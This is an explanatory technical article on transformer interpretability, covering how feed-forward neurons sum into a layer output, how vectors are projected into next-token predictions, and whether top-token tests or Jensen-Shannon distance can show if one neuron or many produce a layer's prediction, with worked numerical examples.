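# Measuring whether one neuron or many produce a transformer layer's prediction

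## How a feed-forward layer adds up its neurons and how a vector is read as a prediction

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers as vectors, or lists of numbers. About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, each of which adds up vectors from thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers can translate any of these vectors, or their sum, into a prediction of the next word. They can therefore check whether the layer's prediction resembles that of any single neuron in it.

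### Tokens and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. On entry, each token becomes a vector by lookup in a table. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes one block of the model as two additions:

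x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward layer does no such mixing: as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes it, the same weights act on every position independently. By the time the layer works on the last word of "the cat sat on the", though, attention has already added information about the earlier words, so the vector at that one position stands for the whole phrase. (Models also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that most interpretability work leaves out of its equations.)

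Some recent designs widen the residual stream by using several parallel streams instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes such a design, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports four streams in the smaller model of the family. A learned mapping distributes each layer's output among the streams. That output is still a single vector of ordinary width, so the following description of the inside of a layer applies to these models too.

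### The layer as a sum

Each neuron has two sets of weights. Its reading weights, kᵢ for neuron number i, determine how strongly it responds to the input x. Its value vector, vᵢ, is the fixed direction that it adds to the output. In the older and simpler kind of layer the response is

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies the two vectors place by place and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The function f is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result mᵢ is the neuron's coefficient, and the layer's output is

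y = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

Some models add a constant vector, the bias, to this sum. A neuron's write is the product mᵢvᵢ, the vector it adds on a given input. Training fixes the value vectors, so only the coefficients change from one input to the next.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta, 2026) describes a current open model with a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, 52 layers, a residual stream of 6,656 numbers and 19,968 neurons in every layer. The model has just over a million neurons, and each layer adds up almost 20,000 vectors for every token it handles.

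### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a way of reading this sum in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that most later work adopted. A key-value memory stores pairs of keys and values. It compares a query with every key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The feed-forward formula has the same form, with the reading weights as keys and the value vectors as values. The one difference is that the matching weights in a classical key-value memory must add up to one, while the coefficients of a feed-forward layer can add up to anything.

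"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines what the neurons' keys respond to, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of ten sampled neurons per layer, graduate students read the 25 text beginnings that gave the neuron its highest coefficients and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the retrieved texts fitted some pattern. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

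The evidence on value vectors is weaker. The experiment compared each value vector's top token with the token that actually came next in the text that activated its neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some individual cases are stronger. For example, one value vector in layer 15 favours "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated its neuron most. The experiment covered only neurons' strongest responses, so it did not test how they behave at the moderate coefficients that make up much of an ordinary sum.

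### Gated layers

Most current models use a different feed-forward layer, with a gate. The commonest version is SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two reading vectors instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic. One reading vector gives a gate value g, the other an input value u, each by a dot product with x, and the coefficient is

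m = Swish(g) × u

Swish, also called SiLU, is g multiplied by σ(g), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) gives the same formula. Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is strongly negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

The layer is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors, so the key-value reading still applies. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) treats the gate as something that amplifies or suppresses each memory. An experiment in *STEM* (2026) suggests that context matters most in the gate. Replacing the gate weights with a table indexed only by the current token made the model worse, while replacing the input weights in the same way made it better.

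With a gate, a neuron's coefficient can be strongly negative, whereas with ReLU it is always zero or positive. A negative coefficient makes the neuron subtract its value vector, so the same neuron can raise a token's score in one sentence and lower it in another. For example, if g = 2 and u = −1.5, Swish(g) is 1.76 and the coefficient is −2.64. If g = −1 and u stays the same, both factors are negative and the coefficient is +0.40.

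Unlike ReLU layers, gated layers also don't set many coefficients to exactly zero. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the coefficients clustered tightly around zero. Dropping the smallest 70% raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. Most writes are therefore close to negligible, but the remaining 30% is still about 6,000 neurons in a layer the size of Muse Glimmer's.

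Mixture-of-experts models split a layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the output as a sum over experts and, within each expert, over neurons. Each neuron's contribution is also multiplied by its expert's routing weight, which is zero for experts the router doesn't pick. When counting neurons, one can include this weight in the neuron's coefficient.

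*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. This comparison helps test whether individual neurons in gated models are still worth reading. In one test, classifiers are trained to recognise properties of a text from a few activations. On a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy was 0.876 with neurons and 0.879 with autoencoder features. It was 0.837 with a transformer whose weights were random and untrained, so the test only weakly separates good features from meaningless ones.

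### From a vector to a prediction

A transformer turns its final vector into probabilities in two steps. It first multiplies the vector by the output matrix, E, which has one row for each token. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The transformer then applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. This gives every token a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

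Nothing in this arithmetic requires the final vector. Any vector of the right length will do, and applying the two steps to an internal vector is vocabulary projection. It assumes that the output matrix is also the right dictionary for vectors from the middle of the model, an assumption open to doubt, above all in early layers. Applied to one value vector it gives the neuron prediction, and applied to the layer's output it gives the layer prediction:

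pᵢ = softmax(E vᵢ)

p = softmax(E y)

The neuron prediction leaves out the coefficient. The layer prediction leaves out the residual stream, so it is what the model would predict from this layer's output alone. *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines both predictions this way.

A made-up layer with four neurons shows how the two relate. The vocabulary has three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "juice", and every vector is a list of three logits in that order.

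| | Value vector | Coefficient | Prediction (tea, coffee, juice) | Length of write | Probability shifted by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6.2, 6, 7 | 1 | 25%, 20%, 55% | 11.1 | 5 points |
| Neuron B | 0, 0, 4 | −1 | 2%, 2%, 96% | 4.0 | 26 points |
| Neuron C | 2, 2.2, 0 | 0.5 | 42%, 52%, 6% | 1.5 | 3 points |
| Neuron D | 3, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 91%, 4.5%, 4.5% | 0.3 | 7 points |
| Layer | 7.5, 7.1, 3 (the sum) | | 59%, 40%, 1% | | |

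For the layer, the exponentials of the three logits are about 1,808, 1,212 and 20. Their total is 3,040, which gives "tea" 59%.

Leaving out the coefficient changes the probabilities. Neuron D's value vector gives "tea" 91%, but the neuron actually writes a tenth of that vector, which would give "tea" only 40%. Geva and colleagues call such distributions uncalibrated for this reason, and point out that the ranking of the tokens does not depend on the coefficient. That is true for any active neuron in their ReLU model, but not for neuron B, whose coefficient is negative. Its neuron prediction is "juice" at 96%, yet it pushes "juice" down in this layer.

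Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Neuron A's vector therefore has little effect on the prediction, even though it is very long, because it raises all tokens' logits nearly equally.

Logits add up across neurons, since E y = Σᵢ mᵢ E vᵢ, but probabilities do not. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) explains that each write multiplies every token's probability by a factor specific to that token, before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A token that gets a moderately high logit from many neurons can therefore end up more probable than any single neuron's top token. For example, two neurons with coefficients of 1 might give "tea", "coffee" and "juice" logits of (3, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, 3). The first neuron ranks "tea" highest and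 the second ranks "juice" highest, but their logits sum to (1, 4, 1), which gives "coffee" a probability of 91%.

### Four meanings of "one neuron dominates"

Whether one neuron or many produce a layer's prediction depends on what it means for one neuron to dominate, and the literature uses at least four definitions.

- **Same top token:** the token with the highest probability in the neuron prediction is also the one with the highest probability in the layer prediction.
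- **Closest distribution:** the neuron prediction, over the whole vocabulary, lies much nearer to the layer prediction than the other neurons' predictions do.
- **Largest write:** the neuron's write, measured as the absolute value of its coefficient times the length of its value vector, is larger than any other neuron's.
- **Largest removal effect:** replacing the neuron's coefficient with zero or with its average changes the result more than doing the same to any other neuron.

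The top-token meaning comes from Geva and colleagues, who found no matching neuron for most of the layer outputs they examined. Gao and colleagues based their Composition Score on the closest distribution. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues rank neurons by the size of the neurons' writes. Researchers in this field usually test cause and effect by removal, or ablation.

In the layer shown in the table, a different neuron fits each of the four meanings. Neuron D has the same top token as the layer, C has the distribution closest to the layer's, A has the largest write, and removing B moves the most probability.

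There is reason to expect such disagreements in real models. Zhang and colleagues note that a component with a large activation may not matter, because a later layer may cancel it. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing the neurons with the largest weights hurt performance, but did not cause the complete collapse that followed the removal of an equal number of "keystone" neurons, chosen by another method. This evidence is indirect, because the size of a neuron's write depends on its coefficient as well as its weights.

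Removing neurons one at a time may also fail to show which ones matter. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes removing neurons from a model with 8,960 per layer and measuring how well it still predicted the tokens of written-out reasoning. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, below the measurement floor of 0.0001 set by rounding error. Adding up the individual effects also failed to predict the effect of removing a group. For groups of 100 neurons, the sum had the wrong sign in 90% of cases.

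## Whether any single neuron predicts the layer's top token

Of the four meanings of dominance, the same top token is the simplest to test. If no neuron prediction shares the layer's top token, that token must come from adding vectors together. In their paper on key-value memories, Geva and colleagues write top(h) for the token that gets the highest logit from a vector h, and they count a layer's output as compositional when

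top(vᵢ) ≠ top(y) for every neuron i

The test takes little compute because one can find every neuron's top token once and store the list. Each new input then needs only one vocabulary projection, for the layer's output.

### The experiment and its result

Geva and colleagues used the same 16-layer model in which they had studied the neurons' keys. It has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. To describe how the model handles new text rather than what it had memorised, they drew 4,000 random prefixes (beginnings of sentences) from the validation set, which it had not seen in training.

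A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, or roughly 410 to 2,050, counting a neuron as active if its coefficient was above zero. The number fell towards layer 10, around where the neurons' patterns shift from shared last words to shared topics.

In every layer, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token for at least about 68% of the inputs. This was true even in the upper layers, where a value vector's top token has some connection with the next word.

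The published condition covers every neuron in the layer, including inactive ones. Typically, at least half of the neurons had a coefficient of zero and added nothing to the output. An inactive neuron whose top token happens to be the same as the layer's still counts as a match. Excluding inactive neurons could only remove matches, so the share of inputs without a match would stay the same or rise.

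Some matches could occur by chance. The model's vocabulary has 267,744 tokens (Geva et al., 2022), and 4,096 neurons can have at most 4,096 different top tokens, or 1.5% of the vocabulary. If every token were equally likely to be the layer's top token, at least 98.5% of inputs would have no match. In the layer with the most matches, about 68% of inputs had none, so matches were much more common than they would be under that assumption. But tokens are not equally likely, so chance could produce more matches than this calculation suggests. If a layer's top token is often "the", and "the" is also the top token of at least one of the 4,096 neurons, the two will often match even if they are unrelated.

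The 2022 paper also includes a comparison that goes beyond the top token. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for concepts shared among a vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In the WikiText model, 55.1% of the value vectors' tokens belonged to some concept. For the outputs of whole layers, the figure was 19.7%, excluding stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation, which is slightly below the 22.7% for random vectors. The pattern was the same in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 36.7% for value vectors, 11.8% for layer outputs and 16% for random vectors. The samples were small, at ten vectors per layer, but the results suggest that adding up the neurons changes much more of the ranking than the top token.

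### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

A top token that belongs to none of the neurons would be impossible if the layer averaged their top choices, and it is surprising even if one imagines the layer averaging their whole predictions. What the layer does is closer to multiplying them. Write ℓᵢ(t) for the logit that value vector vᵢ gives to token t. The neuron prediction is then

pᵢ(t) = exp(ℓᵢ(t)) / Zᵢ

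where Zᵢ is the total of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. The layer's logit for t is the sum of all the mᵢℓᵢ(t). Since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials,

p(t) ∝ Πᵢ exp(ℓᵢ(t))^mᵢ = Πᵢ (Zᵢ pᵢ(t))^mᵢ ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(t)^mᵢ

Here Π stands for a product and ∝ means "proportional to". The totals Zᵢ cancel in the last step because they are the same for every token. The layer prediction is therefore the token-by-token product of the neuron predictions, each raised to the power of its coefficient, rescaled to add up to one. If the layer has a bias, it adds one more factor, which is the same on every input.

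Karpowicz (2025) proves this identity for attention heads in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* and notes that the same algebra applies to any components whose logits are summed.

An example like the earlier one, where two neurons together put "coffee" first, shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose neuron 1 gives tokens A, B and C the logits (3, 2, 0), neuron 2 gives them (0, 2, 3), and both coefficients are 1. The layer's logits are then (3, 4, 3), so its top token is B, which neither neuron ranks first.

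| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of neuron 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Prediction of neuron 2 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Average of the two | 37.0% | 25.9% | 37.0% |
| Layer prediction | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 0.025 for A, 0.067 for B and 0.025 for C, and dividing each by their total gives the last row. B is clearly the top token there, though neither neuron ranks it first. B comes last in the average, and changing the weights would not raise its probability, because both neurons give B 25.9% and so any weighted average does too.

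B is the layer's top token because each neuron gives the other's top token a very low score. As long as all coefficients are positive and there is no bias, a token can outrank a rival in the layer only if it outranks that rival in at least one active neuron, which can be a different neuron for each rival. Here, B outranks C in neuron 1 and A in neuron 2. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the top token would have a single rival, so at least one active neuron would always have the same top token as the layer.

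### Products of experts and pooled opinions

The multiplication rule predates transformers. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) studies models that multiply the distributions of many simple experts and rescale the result. An expert can put much of its probability on wrong outcomes without doing harm, as long as the other experts put theirs on different wrong outcomes. In one example, one expert checks that the tenses in a sentence agree and another checks that singulars and plurals do. Each alone allows a huge number of bad sentences, but few sentences satisfy both.

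Hinton also describes a close precedent for treating neurons as experts. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of neural network with one layer of hidden units, the distribution is a product with exactly one expert per hidden unit. The parallel with a feed-forward layer is looser because the machine's hidden units define distributions as part of the model, while a transformer never computes its neurons' individual predictions. Researchers obtain those by applying softmax to each value vector separately. Karpowicz similarly notes that the separate distributions in his proof need not be predictions that the components actually make.

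A product can be much sharper than its factors, but it isn't always. In the example above, the highest probability falls from 70.5% in each neuron to 57.6% in the layer. Karpowicz works through a tiny transformer in which one attention head gives "fox" 47.3% and another gives its highest probability, 26.7%, to "dog". Their product gives "fox" 43.5%, slightly less than the first head does alone.

Researchers who study combining forecasts call this kind of multiplication a logarithmic opinion pool, and the ordinary average a linear pool. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster puts the chance of an event at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. The linear pool gives about 25%, and the logarithmic pool, with equal weights, gives about 3%.

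The weights in that pool are one half each, so they add up to one, but a layer's coefficients don't have to. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) covers both cases for yes-or-no questions by letting each forecast's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) have any weight. Weights of one half give the geometric mean, and weights of one give the plain product. With weights of one, the 50% forecast has no effect, and the pooled chance stays at 0.1%.

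Scaling all the coefficients by the same factor changes the layer's confidence but not its ranking of the tokens. If both coefficients in the example are 0.5, B gets 45%, and if both are 2, it gets 79%. Changing one coefficient relative to the other can change the top token, but B stays on top as long as each coefficient is less than twice the other. If neuron 1's coefficient rises to 2.5 while neuron 2's stays at 1, the logits become (7.5, 7, 3), A becomes the top token, and the result counts as a match with neuron 1. The boundary at two depends on the example's logits, so the test has no fixed threshold for how much larger one contribution has to be.

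### The same rule one level up

When the layer's output is added to the residual stream, the layer's logits add to the stream's (leaving aside the rescaling that some models apply), so the two predictions multiply. Geva and colleagues compared the stream's top token before and after each layer. It usually stayed the same, even though the layer's top token was mostly a different one. When it did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top token and usually changed to a third token, like B in the example.

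They read 100 such cases from the last layer. The new word was distant in meaning from the old one in 66 of them, as when "people" changed to "same", and related in the other 34, as when "later" became "earlier". They conjectured that the layer acts as a kind of veto, pushing down the stream's top word so that another strong candidate takes its place.

In a product, one very small factor can nearly veto a token. The veto is never absolute, as Karpowicz notes, because the token can still win if its competitors' products are even smaller. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues found little sign of vetoes in most layers. They looked at updates in which a token lost first place and measured the scores it received from the ten largest writes in the layer. The average score was −0.01 in the WikiText model and 0.1 in GPT-2, so most displaced tokens seem to have lost because other tokens' scores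 rose above theirs. In the last few layers, however, some large writes pushed the leading token's score down strongly.

### The inputs where a neuron does match

In the minority of cases where at least one neuron shared the layer's top token, Geva and colleagues found that the target token was a common stop word 60% of the time and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. They suggested that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns, so the layer doesn't need to combine several neurons for them.

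These figures are hard to judge without the same percentages for the inputs that had no match. Stop words make up a large part of any English text, so many targets would be stop words anyway. The figure for short prefixes is more informative. A 20-token sentence has four prefixes with fewer than five tokens, so about a fifth of a random sample from such sentences would be that short, and 43% would be about twice that share.

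The 2022 paper gives better support for caching because it looked at the size of the effects as well as the top tokens. Geva and colleagues grouped similar value vectors and searched for groups that changed the leading token's score by an extreme amount. The groups they found contained only 1.1% of the value vectors in the WikiText model and 1.7% in GPT-2. These groups were active mostly when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Some promoted common words, which fits the caching idea. Others, in the upper layers, promoted rare and generally unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these leave the order of the top candidates unchanged, in which case they would not be supplying a stored answer.

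So single neurons probably dominate on some easy inputs, but a match in the top-token test is weak evidence of this in any particular case, because the matching neuron may have a tiny or zero coefficient. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, the neuron that shared the layer's top token, "tea", had the smallest write.

### How far the top token can be trusted

Unlike measures that use probabilities, the test can use the value vector alone without affecting the result, because a positive coefficient never changes a neuron's ranking of tokens.

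Three features of real models weaken this guarantee:

- **Negative coefficients.** In gated layers a negative coefficient reverses the ranking, so even a layer with a single active neuron could fail to match that neuron's value vector. Taking the top token of the write instead of the value vector solves this.
- **The bias.** Geva and colleagues include it in the layer's output, though it belongs to no neuron. One neuron and the bias can together produce a new top token, so a missing match does not strictly prove that two neurons combined.
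- **The output function.** The WikiText model uses adaptive softmax, which sorts the vocabulary into groups by frequency and rescales the rarer groups separately. Geva and colleagues describe their formula with an ordinary softmax as a simplification. Within a group the order of the tokens still does not depend on a positive coefficient, but between groups it can.

With positive coefficients, no bias and an ordinary softmax, a missing match proves that at least two neurons contributed, but not how many. The result is the same for the two-neuron example and a layer with 2,000 active neurons. A match doesn't prove that only one neuron contributed, either. If 100 neurons contribute equally and all have "the" as their top token, the layer's top token is also "the", so the test finds a match even though each neuron made only 1% of the total contribution. Counting the contributors requires measures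 that take the size of each contribution into account.

The top token also holds very little of a prediction's probability. A plot in the first version of Geva and colleagues' paper shows top-token probabilities of about 0.009% to 0.04% for value vectors. These are at least 24 times what an even spread over the vocabulary would give, but they leave more than 99.9% of the probability on other tokens, which the test does not measure.

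As a result, a negligible contribution can change the test's result when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose neuron 1 gives A, B and C the logits (3, 2.9, 0), and neuron 2 adds only (0, 0.2, 0.3). Neuron 1's prediction is 51.2% for A, 46.3% for B and 2.5% for C. The layer's is 46.0%, 50.9% and 3.1%. Neuron 1 supplies nearly all of the output, and the two distributions are almost the same. But the layer's top token is B, while neuron 1's is A and neuron 2's is C, so the test finds no match. Under a measure that compares whole distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, neuron 1's prediction would be very close to the layer's.

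## The Jensen-Shannon distance between a neuron's prediction and the layer's

The top-token test compares only which token is most probable, not how probable it is. In the near-tie described above, it found no match even though one neuron supplied almost all of the layer's output. Comparing the neuron's and the layer's predictions over the whole vocabulary avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues do this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no token in common. In the near-tie, the large contributor's prediction is only 0.044 from the layer's, while the small contributor's is 0.391 away.

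*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison between layers. It first follows the probabilities of single tokens through a model, then compares predictions over the whole vocabulary to explain them. The predictions read from adjacent layers differed a lot up to about the 18th layer, and after that the difference fell to nearly zero.

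### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Jensen-Shannon distance builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two predictions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log₂(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t. If tokens actually follow P but someone expects them to follow Q, the KL divergence is that person's average extra surprise, in bits. It is zero only if P and Q are the same.

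KL divergence has two defects for comparing a neuron's prediction with the layer's. First, it depends on the order of the two predictions. If P gives "tea" and "coffee" 50% each, and Q gives them 99% and 1%, then KL(P‖Q) is 2.33 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.92 bits. The order makes sense when one distribution is the truth and the other approximates it, but neither prediction is the truth here, so the choice of order would be arbitrary.

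KL divergence's other defect is that it has no upper limit. If Q gives "coffee" 0.01% instead of 1%, KL(P‖Q) rises to 5.64 bits, and each further hundredfold cut adds 3.3 bits. In theory the result is always finite, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens contains many tiny probabilities, and a computer may round some to zero. A single token with almost no probability in one prediction could then determine the whole result.

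### The midpoint and the square root

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures that stay finite even when one distribution rules out a token that the other allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each prediction with the midpoint between them, M, instead of comparing the two directly:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

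The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence:

d(P, Q) = √JS(P, Q)

The midpoint is the ordinary average of the two probability distributions, so it isn't the same as the prediction a layer would make by adding the two sets of logits.

Swapping P and Q doesn't change the distance. Because M is the midpoint of P and Q, M(t) is at least half of P(t), so P(t)/M(t) is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same is true for Q, so the divergence is at most 1 bit and the distance is at most 1. In the "tea" and "coffee" example, the divergence is 0.279 bits when Q gives "coffee" 1%, and it rises only to 0.311 bits when Q gives it 0.01%.

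Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws one token, from P if it lands heads and from Q if it lands tails. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the token gives about the flip. A fair coin flip contains one bit of information, so the divergence is at most one bit.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's predictions under prompts with and without a user's identity. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, has an upper limit and is more numerically stable than KL divergence when the predictions overlap little. With the paper's natural logarithms, the maximum divergence is 0.693 and the maximum distance is 0.833, while both are 1 with base-2 logarithms. Readers therefore need to know which logarithm was used to judge whether a published value is high.

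The square root turns the divergence into a metric, which, like ordinary distance, obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from P to R is never greater than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a metric that differs from this one only by a constant factor. *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence* (Okamura, 2025) fills in details missing from earlier proofs of the triangle inequality. It also proves that raising the divergence to any power above one half does not give a metric, so the divergence itself is not a metric.

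### The distance in the two-neuron example

In the earlier example, neuron 1 ranked A first, neuron 2 ranked C first, and their sum ranked B first. The table compares neuron 1 with the layer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of neuron 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Layer prediction | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Midpoint | 0.459 | 0.418 | 0.124 |
| Contribution to the divergence, in bits | 0.101 | 0.044 | 0.051 |

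For token A, neuron 1's term is ½ × 0.705 × log₂(0.705/0.459), or 0.219, and the layer's term is ½ × 0.212 × log₂(0.212/0.459), or −0.118. Their sum is 0.101. Adding the sums for all three tokens gives a divergence of 0.196 bits, and its square root is a distance of 0.443. Neuron 2 is also 0.443 from the layer, because it has the same probabilities as neuron 1 with A and C swapped, and the layer gives A and C equal probabilities.

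Token C contributes slightly more than token B, even though the two predictions differ by 18 percentage points on C and by 32 on B. This is because the measure depends on ratios as well as differences, and the layer gives C six times as much probability as the neuron does, but gives B only about twice as much.

The example also shows why the square root is necessary. The divergence between the two neurons is 0.537 bits, which is more than the sum of their divergences from the layer, 0.392 bits, so the divergence violates the triangle inequality. The distances satisfy it, since the two neurons are 0.733 apart and their distances from the layer add up to 0.886.

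With a real vocabulary, the sum has tens or hundreds of thousands of terms, but a few can make up most of the total. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that the top 20 tokens, from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the divergence in the high-divergence cases inspected. Those cases involved the final predictions of whole models, which often put most of their probability on a few tokens. Neuron predictions can be much flatter, so their divergence from the layer's prediction is probably spread over many more tokens.

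### Tokens with similar meanings

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the probabilities that two predictions assign to each token, without accounting for similarity between different tokens. For example, the distance between the predictions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) is 0.954 whether the first two tokens are "cat" and "cats" or "cat" and "parliament".

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Given a picture of a small cat, one model puts most of its probability on "cat", a second on "kitten" and a third on "table". The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the first model is the same for the other two. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved between two tokens by the distance between them, and takes the smallest total that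 turns one distribution into the other. Similar tokens are closer together, so moving probability between them adds less to the total. In the "cat" and "cats" example, 0.97 of the probability has to move. If the distance is 0.1 for "cats" and 1 for "parliament", the Wasserstein distances are 0.097 and 0.97.

They used this distance to keep a model close to its starting point during training on human preferences, and it worked better than KL divergence and related measures. This suggests that similarity between tokens is useful information for training, but it isn't direct evidence about how to compare neurons.

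For neurons, the better measure depends on the question. "Cat" and "cats" are not interchangeable after "two", so a neuron that promotes the wrong one makes a different prediction from the layer's. But Geva and colleagues found that the top tokens of a value vector often share a concept. If the question is whether a neuron supplied the layer's topic, the Jensen-Shannon distance can make a relevant neuron look unrelated.

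The Wasserstein distance is also harder to compute. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train small models to imitate large ones, with the distance between two tokens based on how far apart their vectors are in the large model. Exact calculation is too slow for a large vocabulary, and the usual shortcut adds a term that makes the result non-zero even for identical distributions, so *WASD* subtracts a correction. A comparison of neurons would need the same correction, since the distance should be zero exactly when the two predictions are identical.

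### Confident predictions

Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes how much of the probability its prediction gives to the top few tokens, which also changes the distance. Suppose only one neuron in a layer is active, there is no bias, and the neuron's value vector gives tokens A, B and C the logits (3, 2, 0). The neuron produces the entire output, so its distance from the layer should be zero. If the neuron's prediction leaves out the coefficient, the distance is zero only when the coefficient is 1.

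| Coefficient | Layer prediction (A, B, C) | Distance from the neuron prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42%, 35%, 23% | 0.298 |
| 1 | 71%, 26%, 4% | 0 |
| 5 | 99.3%, 0.7%, 0.0% | 0.382 |

When both the neuron and the layer are very confident, the distance adds little to the top-token test. If each gives 98% to a different token, the distance is at least 0.92, wherever the remaining 2% goes. If both give 98% to the same token, the distance is at most about 0.14, because the divergence in bits is never larger than the total variation distance. That is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which can't exceed 0.02 here. In a layer with thousands of confident neurons, all the neurons whose top token differs from the layer's would have distances near 1, and it would be hard to tell which of them came closest.

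A study of compound words seems to show this crowding. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) predicted the vector of a word such as "bookstore" from the vectors of "book" and "store". They measured the similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, then used the Jensen-Shannon measure to compare the distribution of these similarities with the one for random pairs of compounds. For embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, excluding one method that failed everywhere, average similarity ranged from 0.607 to 0.922, while the Jensen-Shannon values ranged only from 0.818 to 0.831.

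The paper describes these values as divergences with a maximum of 1, but they are probably distances computed with natural logarithms, because they are just below that measure's maximum of 0.833. If so, the distributions barely overlap, and the measure can no longer show how much better one method is than another.

### Flat predictions

If all the neuron predictions are nearly flat, they are all at about the same distance from the layer. The triangle inequality shows why. Let U be the uniform prediction, which gives every token the same probability. Then for any neuron i,

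|d(pᵢ, p) − d(U, p)| ≤ d(pᵢ, U)

If every neuron prediction is within 0.1 of U, their distances from the layer can differ by at most 0.2, whichever tokens they favour.

The actual differences can be far smaller than this limit. For example, a layer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might give one token 90% of the probability and spread the rest evenly. A neuron that raises the logits of 100 tokens by 3 makes each of them about 20 times as probable as any other token. This is a clear preference, but the 100 tokens together still get only 2% of the probability. The neuron's distance from the layer is 0.8706 if those tokens include the layer's top token and 0.8714 if they don't, so the distance barely depends on whether the neuron supports the layer's main prediction.

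The neuron in this example gives each of its top tokens a probability of about 0.02%, which is within the range that Geva and colleagues plot for the top tokens of real value vectors. The distances would differ in their model, which has a larger vocabulary and layer predictions of other shapes, but the same problem is likely to arise. Flatness may also explain why Gao and colleagues found that the smallest distance divided by the largest was close to 1 in a model with random weights.

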